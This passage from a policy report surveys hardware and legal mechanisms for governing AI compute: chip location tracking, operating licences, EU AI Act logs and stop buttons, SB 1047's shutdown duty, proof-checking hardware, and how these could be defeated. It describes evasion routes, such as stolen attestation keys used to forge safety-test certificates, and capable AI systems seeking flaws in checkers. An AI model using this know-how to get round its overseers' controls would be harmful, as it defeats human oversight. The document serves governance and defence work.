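The CBO also expects that companies without export licences could supply the information the bill requires for less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a costly mandate on the private sector. The estimate excludes the cost of adding security mechanisms to chips that need an export licence, because US law does not count licence conditions as a mandate. It therefore does not address Hoefer's complaint that law-abiding companies would bear the expense while smugglers continued to use shell companies and third countries.

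### The fear of a back door

A back door is a hidden way to bypass a device's normal security. Nvidia has publicly rejected back doors and kill switches, and the Taipei Times (2025) quotes the company as saying there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". That position does not rule out location tracking if the customer knows about it and nobody can use it to control the chip.

Foreign buyers may not be convinced. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip, which it had been selling in China. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulators cited a claim attributed to unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia could already track and remotely disable its chips. The regulators also mentioned US lawmakers' call for compulsory tracking. Nvidia denied that its products had back doors.

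The Chip Security Act would not require the remote control that the regulators described, but a buyer who accepts a location check could reasonably worry that a future firmware update will add a lock. Chips accept firmware updates from their manufacturer, and Petrie designed his first off-switch to be delivered that way. Fleet Intelligence partly addresses this worry, because its program on customers' servers only collects data and customers can read the source code. They cannot inspect the chip's closed firmware in the same way.

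Tracking could also create security risks. Hoefer warns that attackers could target the tracking features, and that a record of chip locations would reveal where sensitive data centres are. The June text requires the department to prioritise reducing such risks when it develops stronger mechanisms. The department must also propose ways to apply the rules in countries whose privacy laws restrict sending data abroad.

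If buyers distrust American chips, some may turn to other suppliers whose chips the US government cannot track. The bill provides for this by having the department assess foreign competitors every year, and its waiver covers the case where untracked foreign chips become common.

### Foster's plan for operating licences

In 2025 Foster told Reuters that his bill would go beyond tracking and direct regulators to prevent chips from booting without a proper licence under the export rules. The June text has no such requirement.

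According to Newsroom America, he now plans to revive the idea by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. This resembles the offline licensing that Petrie and others have proposed. Under the Chip Security Act, a smuggled chip that sends no signal can keep working, whereas under a strict licensing law it would stop when its licence expired, wherever it was.

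How well Foster's proposal would work depends on details that Foster has not yet published. If a chip needed a licence only to join a network, a smuggler might still be able to use it in a single isolated machine. Training a large model takes many connected chips, so a lock on the links between them would be more effective than one that only blocked access to the internet. Foster would also have to settle who holds the signing keys and how long each licence lasts.

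His party will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and he told MIT Technology Review that the Nvidia scandal had increased his colleagues' support for tracking. A law requiring an off-switch would be harder to pass, because Nvidia opposes kill switches outright and foreign buyers who now worry about a possible lock would face a real one.

### Logs and stop buttons in the EU's AI Act

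Articles 12 and 14 of the EU's AI Act already require "high-risk" AI systems to log what they do and to have a way for people to stop them. These systems include AI used to screen job applicants, mark exams or assess whether someone should get a loan. The shop's refund agent from the earlier example would probably not count. The two articles cover a general-purpose language model only when someone builds it into a high-risk system.

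The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force a few days earlier and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

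Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and notice substantial changes to it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The Act does not list the fields a log must contain for most other high-risk systems. Other articles require the companies that supply and use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

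The EU AI Act's logging rules don't require special hardware, digital signatures or a copy of the log outside the company. If a rejected applicant complains that recruitment software discriminated against her, a regulator can demand the logs, but if the company edited them first, no broken signature or hash would reveal the change. The Act does require high-risk systems to resist tampering by "unauthorised third parties", but that doesn't help when the system's operator alters the record. A company could use chained and signed receipts to meet Article 12, which would give the regulator better evidence, but the article doesn't require them.

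Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a high-risk system be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. An ordinary software button can satisfy this.

The requirement for a safe state is useful because cutting the power to an AI system that controls a machine might leave the machine in a dangerous position. A well-designed stop function would finish or reverse the movement first. But a software stop function may fail if the software has a fault or an attacker has taken it over. A designer could include a software stop for normal use and a power switch as a backup.

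The button also belongs to the company using the system. It lets an employee who notices a problem stop the system, but outsiders can't use it to stop a company that wants to keep the system running. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a dangerous system, but the company itself has to carry out the order.

### California's vetoed shutdown duty

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have required a shutdown capability for the largest AI models, but it did not become law. The bill mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training, the model itself and any modified versions under the developer's control.

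The last condition excluded copies that the developer did not control. The developer would have had no duty to stop copies of weights that had been stolen or that it had published, and in practice no way to do so. The bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, a risk with any off-switch.

The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to cut off certain customers. If a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the company would have had to be able to shut down everything that customer was using to train or run models. This could have given someone other than the developer a way to stop a dangerous system, although the bill did not give the state its own off-switch.

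Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings. Neither of the bill's shutdown duties would have required special hardware or a signed record that the shutdown had worked. For a cluster operator, the ability to close the customer's account or cut power to the racks would have been enough.

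## Hardware that runs only software proved safe

A shutdown duty like the one in SB 1047 helps only after someone has noticed that an AI system is dangerous. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes hardware that would prevent dangerous software from running at all. A chip would start a program only if the program came with a mathematical proof that it obeys an agreed set of rules.

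The rules could concern what the software does, whereas a licence or a cap on operations limits only how much it computes. A proof would also cover everything the program could do, while tests, as Tegmark and Omohundro put it, can reveal problems but can't establish that there are none.

### Programs that carry proofs

A formal specification is an exact mathematical description of what a program must do or must never do. Proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, is a program packaged with a proof that it meets its specification. Early proofs covered simple properties, such as that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find proofs of much more complicated properties.

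Provably compliant hardware would run only code of this kind:

1. People write the specification, with help from AI.
2. An AI system writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. The hardware checks every step of the proof and confirms that it concerns this program and this specification.
4. If the check succeeds, the program runs. Otherwise the hardware refuses it.

The AI system may write the program and the proof, but never the checker. An operating system could record which proofs it had checked, so it would check each program only once.

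Provable contracts extend the idea to actions in the world. Secure hardware inside a drone, a factory robot or a DNA synthesiser would check that an action complies with a formal rule before the machine carried it out. The permit gates for AI agents also check an action before it happens, but they check whether a policy allows it, while a provable contract could require proof of what the action will lead to. "Meta-contracts" would govern changes to the contracts, for example by specifying a voting procedure.

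Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the plan with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it with drones. The design software, the AI chips, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage. Tegmark and Omohundro would apply this requirement first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to AI chips and the factories that make them.

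### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom (an agreed starting assumption) or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A checker can verify the statements one by one without understanding the overall argument. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that is only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

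Finding a proof means searching through an enormous number of candidates, while a checker has to read only the one it receives. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50^100, or about 10^170, possible strings of 100 symbols. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) compares this to a needle in a haystack, which is much easier to recognise than to find.

Splitting a proof into parts makes the search shorter. If finding a long proof takes 2^(2n) attempts, finding its two halves separately takes 2^n + 2^n. When n is 20, the number of attempts falls from about 1.1 trillion to 2.1 million. AI systems have also improved quickly at such searches. Tegmark and Omohundro report that one system proved 56.5 per cent of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and another proved 82.6 per cent in 2022.

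Proponents think the method would work even against an AI system far more capable than any human, because checking a proof is easier than finding one. Such a system might write a proof too long for anyone to follow, but a correct checker would still reject any supposed proof of a false theorem. People would need to understand only the specification and the checker, and could accept proofs from an AI system they didn't trust.

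Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is sufficient. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate the property, which a hostile AI system may find. Peter McCluskey (2023), in a review also called *Provably Safe AI*, finds this reasonable only if the search for a proof has unlimited computing power and the property is exactly what people need. If the property is stricter than necessary, a harmless system may also have no proof.

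A capable adversary would look for a bug in the checker, tamper with the hardware, or write a harmful program that still meets the specification, rather than attack the theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge the hardware problem and describe a chip in which a hidden capacitor charges a little each time a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a back door. They list reliable sensors, provable tamper detection and a way to model hardware exactly among the unsolved problems.

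### A valve that opens only on proof

Suppose gas flows through a valve into a pipe that can hold 10 bar of pressure. AI software decides when to open the valve, but a protected device moves it only on proof that the pressure will stay at or below 10 bar until the valve has closed again. Engineers first have to describe the equipment in numbers:

| Part | Assumption in the model |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Its reading is within 0.2 bar of the true pressure |
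| Gas supply | It raises the pressure by 0.3 to 0.5 bar a second while gas is flowing |
| Valve | It closes fully within 1 second of the command |
| Pipe | It holds any pressure up to 10 bar |

The sensor reads 6.0 bar, and the software asks to open the valve for 5 seconds. It supplies this proof:

1. The pressure at the start is at most 6.0 + 0.2 = 6.2 bar.
2. Gas flows for at most 5 + 1 = 6 seconds.
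3. The pressure rises by at most 0.5 × 6 = 3.0 bar.
4. The pressure therefore never exceeds 6.2 + 3.0 = 9.2 bar.

The device checks these steps, confirms that the reading is recent and comes from the right sensor, and opens the valve. It would refuse a request for 7 seconds, because the worst case is 6.2 + 0.5 × 8 = 10.2 bar. At a typical rate of 0.4 bar a second, the pressure would stay under the limit, so the guarantee means that the device refuses some harmless requests.

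Omohundro recommends the same approach for more complicated systems. The proof uses ranges certain to contain the true values and shows that the range of possible outcomes doesn't overlap the unsafe region.

The proof applies to the pipe described in the table, which may no longer match the real one. If a blockage makes the pressure rise by 0.9 bar a second, the approved request could take it to 6.2 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.6 bar. If corrosion has weakened the pipe, it might burst at 8 bar. The checker would accept the proof in both cases because it has no information about the blockage or the corrosion. A second sensor might show that the readings no longer fit the model. A mechanical relief valve would be better still, because it works whether or not the model is right.

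The rule also doesn't cover where the gas goes next. Refusing to open the valve isn't always the safe choice. If the valve supplied cooling water to a reactor, a device that kept it shut because it had no proof could cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

### "Do no harm" has no formal statement

The pressure rule was easy to write because it limits one number, but nobody has an agreed formal statement of "don't harm humans". Tegmark and Omohundro reply that much can be done first with rules that are easy to state, especially in computer security. The flaw Sokolov found in the Veraison verifier supports their point. "Reject any evidence whose nonce differs from the one issued" is a short, exact rule, and trying to prove that the software obeyed it would have exposed the missing comparison.

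Rules about the outside world are much harder. In a discussion of the proposal on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that nobody can write a formula for whether a picture contains a dog. The best definition available is whatever a trained neural network has learned, so the specification would itself be an unverified network.

Omohundro answered that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. His examples for software include never reading memory outside the program's own area and never exposing private information. For dangerous equipment, he would begin with digital versions of existing human rules, such as those for biohazard laboratories.

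But most of his software rules concern the program's own workings, and a program can follow them all and still damage other systems. Another LessWrong reader gave the example of a program that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database by sending it a series of ordinary-looking requests. To rule this out for a program such as an AI agent with internet access, the specification would have to describe every system the program might contact.

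Someone also has to translate each rule from English into mathematics. AI tools can help, but a reader worried that the rule "no one can fly this plane into a building" might become a mass of formulas as hard to read as a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of this step, which helps only if those people can tell whether the formulas express the intended rule.

### A proof about a model is not a proof about the world

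In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) place Tegmark and Omohundro's plan in a wider family of approaches. Each needs a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than proof that harm is impossible.

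In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He maintains a widely used software-testing tool and favours formal verification as one method among several, but thinks its advocates claim too much.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes the case at greater length. He describes how engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. They proved that the design had none of the internal errors they checked for, but the proof did not cover parachutes, weather or a defective transistor. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk to a Mars mission, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

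Proofs about biology are even less feasible. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The model would also need accurate starting data. When Google researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, they produced 1,400 terabytes of data. At that rate, a complete brain would take about 1.4 billion terabytes.

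Omohundro replied to Dickson on several points:

- Physicists already have equations that accurately describe everything in ordinary experience, and engineers have well-tested models built on them. People rely on millions of bridges designed this way. A proof could confirm that a new bridge follows the engineers' rules.
- A DNA synthesiser doesn't need to predict what a sequence would do. It could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a government database or a review committee.
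- Powerful AI systems will soon attack ordinary infrastructure, so society needs better guarantees even if they are hard to obtain.

Another reader objected to the bridge argument, saying that engineers' rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, but that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still build in a weakness. This matters because the proposal lets an untrusted AI system do the designing. Omohundro agreed that today's rules aren't enough against such an adversary and said that the formal models would have to include the adversary's possible actions.

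His answer about DNA is more practical, but it guarantees less. The 2023 paper describes design software that would reject anything not "provably safe for humans". With signatures, the proof would show only that the machine follows an approved list. That guarantee is worthwhile, but it is much closer to a licence than to a proof of safety, because people would still have to judge what belongs on the list.

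A safety proof applies only if its model matches the machine actually in use. Dickson points out that the owner of a synthesiser can't easily confirm that its circuits match the ones in the proof, and that the user of an online chatbot has even less evidence. Remote attestation could help, but the chip might contain a manufacturing fault or a back door, so inspectors would still need to examine the hardware.

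A chip can behave differently from the model used in a proof even when its logic has no fault. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof that assumes memory stores bits perfectly doesn't cover this. Omohundro, who raised the example, would extend the model to the physics of the memory and have AI rewrite programs to avoid the read patterns that flip bits.

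### Large neural networks

The AI systems that people most want to control are neural networks, and it is very hard to prove anything useful about them. According to Hatfield-Dodds, even a small model with a few billion weights is far too large for existing verification tools. Treating the chip's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the proof, but he says the conclusions would then be irrelevant to the real system.

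The ranges that worked for the valve also become too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0. A simple method that treats the two x's as unrelated calculates a lowest value of 0 − 1 and a highest value of 1 − 0, so it concludes that the answer lies between −1 and 1. In a network with billions of such steps, the errors can grow until the proven range includes almost any output.

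Omohundro notes that splitting the range gives tighter bounds. With ten equal pieces, the computed bounds for x − x are −0.1 and 0.1. But cutting each input's range in half produces 2^n pieces for n inputs, or more than a trillion for 40 inputs. More sophisticated methods avoid some of this work, but nobody has shown that they can handle a large language model.

Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by using neural networks to discover methods and then running those methods as ordinary, verified code. In his talk, Tegmark describes a small demonstration with Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool extracted the method as a Python program. They then used Dafny, a verification language, to prove that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including ones the network had never seen.

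Addition is an unusually favourable case because it has a complete definition that fits on one line, but there is no such definition of a helpful answer or a good translation. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that ordinary code will match neural networks at the tasks they do best. If it doesn't, developers would have a strong reason to keep using the networks.

McCluskey also points out that a developer has to run a new network to train it, and hardware that accepts only proven code would block this. He suggests that the training software might instead come with a proof that no information about the network could get out until the network had passed its own safety proof. Developers would then find it hard to work out why a network had failed, because they couldn't test it freely.

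He still thought the strategy had about a 50 per cent chance of significantly reducing the risk from AI if the whole world agreed to require it. He found it hard to see how such an agreement would come about.

### Progress since the proposal

Engineers had verified some important systems before AI could help much. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which took enormous effort to prove correct. Chip makers also verify parts of their processors, but this can be slow. In one 2023 case, the proof for a circuit that divides numbers took 7.5 hours of computing. Engineers still rely on simulation to test whole chips.

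In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), Goldhaber and Omohundro expected AI to speed this up dramatically. They reported that many specialists thought AI would prove theorems at a PhD level within about two years. In their optimistic scenario, an open model released in 2025 would rewrite the world's software in verified form, and security holes would "rapidly disappear". That hasn't happened, as the Veraison flaw Sokolov found in 2026 shows.

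The plan needed more than faster proof-writing. After the reasoning models R1 and o3 appeared, Omohundro wrote that powerful tools for producing proofs and verified software would soon be widely available. But even with a tool that can prove any true theorem, users would still have to decide which theorem to prove and check whether their model of a pipe is accurate.

A bet about a mechanical lock gives some idea of progress with physical devices. Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed designing a lock that is provably impossible to pick. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 from someone who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that, by the end of 2026, nobody will have both verified such a design and made at least three working copies. If the locks exist by then, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick them.

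Readers immediately asked what counts as picking, such as whether an electronic key that adjusts its own shape would be allowed. The co-author later put his chance of success below 10 per cent, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. One bet is weak evidence, and a lack of interest doesn't prove that the task is impossible. Still, an AI chip is probably harder to prove safe than a lock, because it has billions of transistors instead of a handful of moving parts, and its owner may want to cheat.

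AI chips that check safety proofs before running code remain a proposal. The secure boot systems in existing chips check who signed a program, but not whether it has been proved safe. They could support a weaker version of the plan, in which an organisation would check each proof on its own computers and sign the program's hash, and chips would run only signed programs. This would need much less new hardware, but everyone would have to trust the organisation to check the proofs honestly.

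## How the mechanisms compare in tamper protection and readiness

Nobody has yet built proof-checking chips or some of the other mechanisms. The mechanisms vary widely in how soon they could be used and how well they would withstand an owner's attempts to defeat them.

### A scale of readiness

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, reviews 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Ansari rates each on a four-point scale:

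| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | On-site inspections, export controls, power readings that reveal large sites |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registers, location checks in software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but there is no working prototype | Secure meters in chips, hardware off-switches, flexHEG's signed claims |
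| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only if several parties sign |

Ansari then considers which mechanisms would suit domestic regulation, agreements between two states, treaties with many members, and voluntary self-regulation. Ansari's central finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. A government regulating its own companies can largely rely on cloud providers' billing records and their ability to cut off customers, both of which exist today. A treaty between many states would need secure meters, proof of how developers trained their models, and hardware off-switches, all of which require R&D.

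On-site inspections, chip registers and power monitoring are exceptions, because they also score highly for treaties and are deployable or near-term. Ansari recommends that countries start agreeing on standards for registers now, without waiting for the other mechanisms.

The ratings come from a review of papers published between 2022 and 2026, not from tests or a survey of experts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious assessment. Chip makers and intelligence agencies may have more advanced unpublished work.

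Some of the review's sources were also out of date. It rated TEEs lower for lacking multi-chip support, although Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, had described such support eight months earlier. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA now advertises the same protection for a whole rack of its Vera Rubin chips. TEEs are therefore closer to handling large models than the rating suggests, but they are still just as vulnerable to an owner who attacks the hardware.

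### The cases side by side

Ansari does not rate network taps, agent receipts or proof-checking hardware, so the table describes how far work on them has got.

| Mechanism | What it stops | What it proves | Attacker it is meant to resist | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch in the power supply | Every machine it supplies | Nothing by itself | An AI system or operator at a known site | Existing technology, but officials may lack the authority to use it |
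| Licences in firmware | A chip without a valid licence | Nothing about the chip's work | Owners who cannot afford to attack thousands of chips | Within a year on existing chips, by Petrie's 2024 estimate |
| Thousands of locks in each chip | A chip without valid licences | Nothing about the chip's work | A secret billion-dollar project and, ideally, a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| flexHEG | Computing that breaks an agreed rule | Claims about what the chip computed | Rival states | Requires R&D |
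| Leases and tests in TEEs | One copy of a leased model | Which model got which score | Intruders and other software, but not someone who opens the machine | On sale, but requires R&D for use against a hostile owner |
| Agent receipts and gates | Tool calls without permission (gates only) | What the agent did, if someone recorded it | Someone who edits the log without the signing key | Drafts and sample code |
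| Network taps | Nothing | Whether sampled traffic matches the declared work | A state that cheats in secret | Working draft; nobody has built the full system |
| Chip location checks | Nothing | How far the chip was from a server at that moment | Smugglers | Near-term in software |
| Stop buttons and logs under the EU's AI Act | The system, if its user presses the button | What the company's own log contains | Outsiders, but not the company | Duties begin in December 2027 |
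| Proof-checking hardware | Programs without a valid proof | That a program meets its specification | AI systems more capable than people | Proposal |

### Three classes of attacker

Ansari divides attackers into companies, well-funded non-state groups, and states.

Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly attack the software. They might modify poorly protected firmware, disguise one kind of job as another, or exploit a bug in the licence check. Signed firmware and secure boot can in principle prevent attacks on firmware, and advanced AI chips already have both.

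A well-funded group can also buy equipment to work out a chip's secrets from its power consumption or radio emissions. Petrie names such a group as the main adversary for the embedded locks, but Ansari doubts that a 40,000-transistor lock can resist this equipment. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protection against it takes extra space, power and design work. An H100 may have room for the larger locks. If protection tripled the size of every lock, 10,000 of them would use 1.5 per cent of the chip's transistors instead of 0.5 per cent.

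States have laboratories that can open a chip and rewire its circuits. Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and considers a backdoor added during design or manufacture the more serious threat. Such a backdoor would be in every chip in the production run.

Some physical tampering is easier to repeat. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. To make this harder, they suggest that a card's components check one another's identity, so that they will not work with substitutes. They also note that the microscopes and ion beams used to attack chips are getting cheaper, so smaller groups may become able to carry out some attacks that now need a state's resources.

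### What one stolen key can do

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines extracted attestation keys from commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs), which also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, according to SecurityWeek.

The processor makers do not promise to prevent such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change its position that they are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* notice (2025) says the same and adds that the company plans no mitigations. But AMD has released mitigations for another attack that needs physical access and falls outside its threat model, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

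Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that secure enclaves are meant specifically to guard against physical access. Rob Stubbs, a reader, replied that their main benefits are protecting data from malicious software on the same machine and confirming which code is running. He wrote that protecting the whole machine from physical attack would require anti-tamper measures like those in hardware security modules.

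The gap matters most when the machine's owner is the suspect, because the guards who keep other attackers out work for the owner.

An owner who extracted the private key from one server could do all of the following:

- Sign a certificate saying that a model scored 95 per cent on a safety test that never took place.
- Attach a false attestation to an agent's receipt, so that a modified model looks like the approved one.
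- Answer location checks on behalf of a smuggled chip.
- Send a false attestation from an ordinary computer to a key management system, which would then release a leased model's weights.

Older records become doubtful too, because a signature does not show when it was made. Suppose inspectors learn in June that someone copied a key in January. They can no longer rely on anything signed with that key since January, and a record dated the previous autumn could be a recent forgery. As with Figuera's receipts, they can still trust a record if an independent log accepted it before the theft, but they cannot tell which records those are unless they know when the theft happened.

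The damage also depends on how the Verifier identifies chips. If it accepts any genuine chip of the right model, a thief can use one stolen key to sign for a whole building of unprotected machines. If it has a register of chips and requires each one to sign with its own key, the thief needs a key for every chip he impersonates. Inspectors might also notice if one chip appeared to do as much work as a hundred chips.

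Petrie's main design for an off-switch is less exposed to this problem, because its locks hold no private key.

### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

O'Gara and colleagues think these mechanisms may have to withstand attacks by states. Secretly evading a limit on AI could bring a large military or economic advantage, so a government might spend heavily on it. They also argue that regulators won't trust the mechanisms, and companies won't adopt them, without strong evidence that defeating them is too costly. To provide that evidence, they propose several layers of defence, formal verification of the most important components, and regular audits.

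For companies and non-state groups, Ansari considers it enough to make cheating more expensive than compliance. If a state attacks its own chips, the hardware only has to preserve evidence for inspectors to find later. This approach follows the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies nuclear agreements by inspecting sites and accounting for material.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, takes a position between these two. It argues that verification should work even against a state determined to hide its violations, but that no single device has to be unbreakable because the six layers of checks support one another. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, but whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner.

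Stronger protection creates practical problems. An enclosure that destroys its keys when it detects an intruder may also destroy them by mistake. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every 100 years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. Sensors also need power while the chips are in transit. O'Gara and colleagues suggest shipping the chips with a continuous power supply, much as hauliers do with refrigerated food.

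Ansari's argument about the cost of repeating an attack is convincing for off-switches. Someone who wants to train a large model in secret needs thousands of working chips, so unlocking one or two achieves little. The argument is weaker for signed records, because a single stolen key may be enough to forge them. If an owner has tampered with one chip out of 10,000, inspectors who examine 100 at random have only a 1 per cent chance of picking it. Even then, they will find nothing if the owner copied the key without leaving a mark.

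Tamper evidence doesn't help against a backdoor added at the factory, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states. Nobody would have opened the hardware, so the seals would be intact. Every chip from that production run would contain the flaw, so inspectors could easily find a sample, but they would have to recognise the flaw among billions of transistors. According to Baker and colleagues, checking a scanned chip against its published design is an unsolved research problem.

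The comparison with nuclear safeguards also has limits. Nuclear material gives off radiation that detectors at a border can pick up, while a smuggled AI chip gives off nothing distinctive. Inspectors also need a state's consent to enter. Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable, but the strictest kind is not yet feasible, according to Brundage and colleagues. The highest level of their auditing framework, which Ansari cites, combines short-notice inspections, hardware attestation, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring.

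Tamper evidence and regular inspections may be enough for an off-switch, if inspectors arrive before an owner can unlock thousands of chips. A signing key needs much stronger protection, or a second source of evidence that doesn't depend on the same key.

### The time it would take

Ansari relies on an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms. Widespread deployment would take about 4 more years, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. If development had started when Ansari's review appeared in April 2026, the mechanisms would come into wide use between October 2031 and April 2034.

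Governments can require such features most easily while only a few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan dominates production, and its only rivals are Samsung and Intel. If production spread to countries outside an agreement, buyers could get chips without locks or meters. Ansari's charts show this opportunity closing around 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. In the pessimistic scenario, the mechanisms would be ready in time only if they were developed quickly.

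These dates are rough. Ansari's sources disagree about China. One describes its chip industry as generations behind in important equipment, while another reports that Chinese chips are close to recent Western designs. Export controls could also shorten the time available. Ansari cites a game-theory model in which very strict controls encourage the rival country to develop its own chips faster.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have also begun designing AI chips, so more companies would have to build in each mechanism.

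Chips already in use are a further problem. O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of about three years for an AI chip. If every new chip had a lock from a certain date and every old one stopped working after exactly three years, the locked share would grow as follows:

| Years after locks become standard | Locked share if output stays constant | Locked share if output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
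| 1 | 33% | 57% |
| 2 | 67% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

Fast growth in production raises the locked share of chips sooner, but manufacturers also sell many more unlocked chips before the change. A secret project needs a certain number of unlocked chips, and a small share of several million would be enough. Owners would also have a good reason to keep old chips running for longer than three years.

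O'Gara and colleagues favour mechanisms that can be added to existing hardware. Baker and colleagues say that data centres could add some kinds of network tap to AI chips already in use. Replacing hardware regularly can help security, because each new generation can correct the flaws of the last and force attackers to start again.

Ansari advises governments to fund research on the immature mechanisms and not to pass laws that assume they already exist. Location checks in software are a safer basis for a law. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers for these checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.
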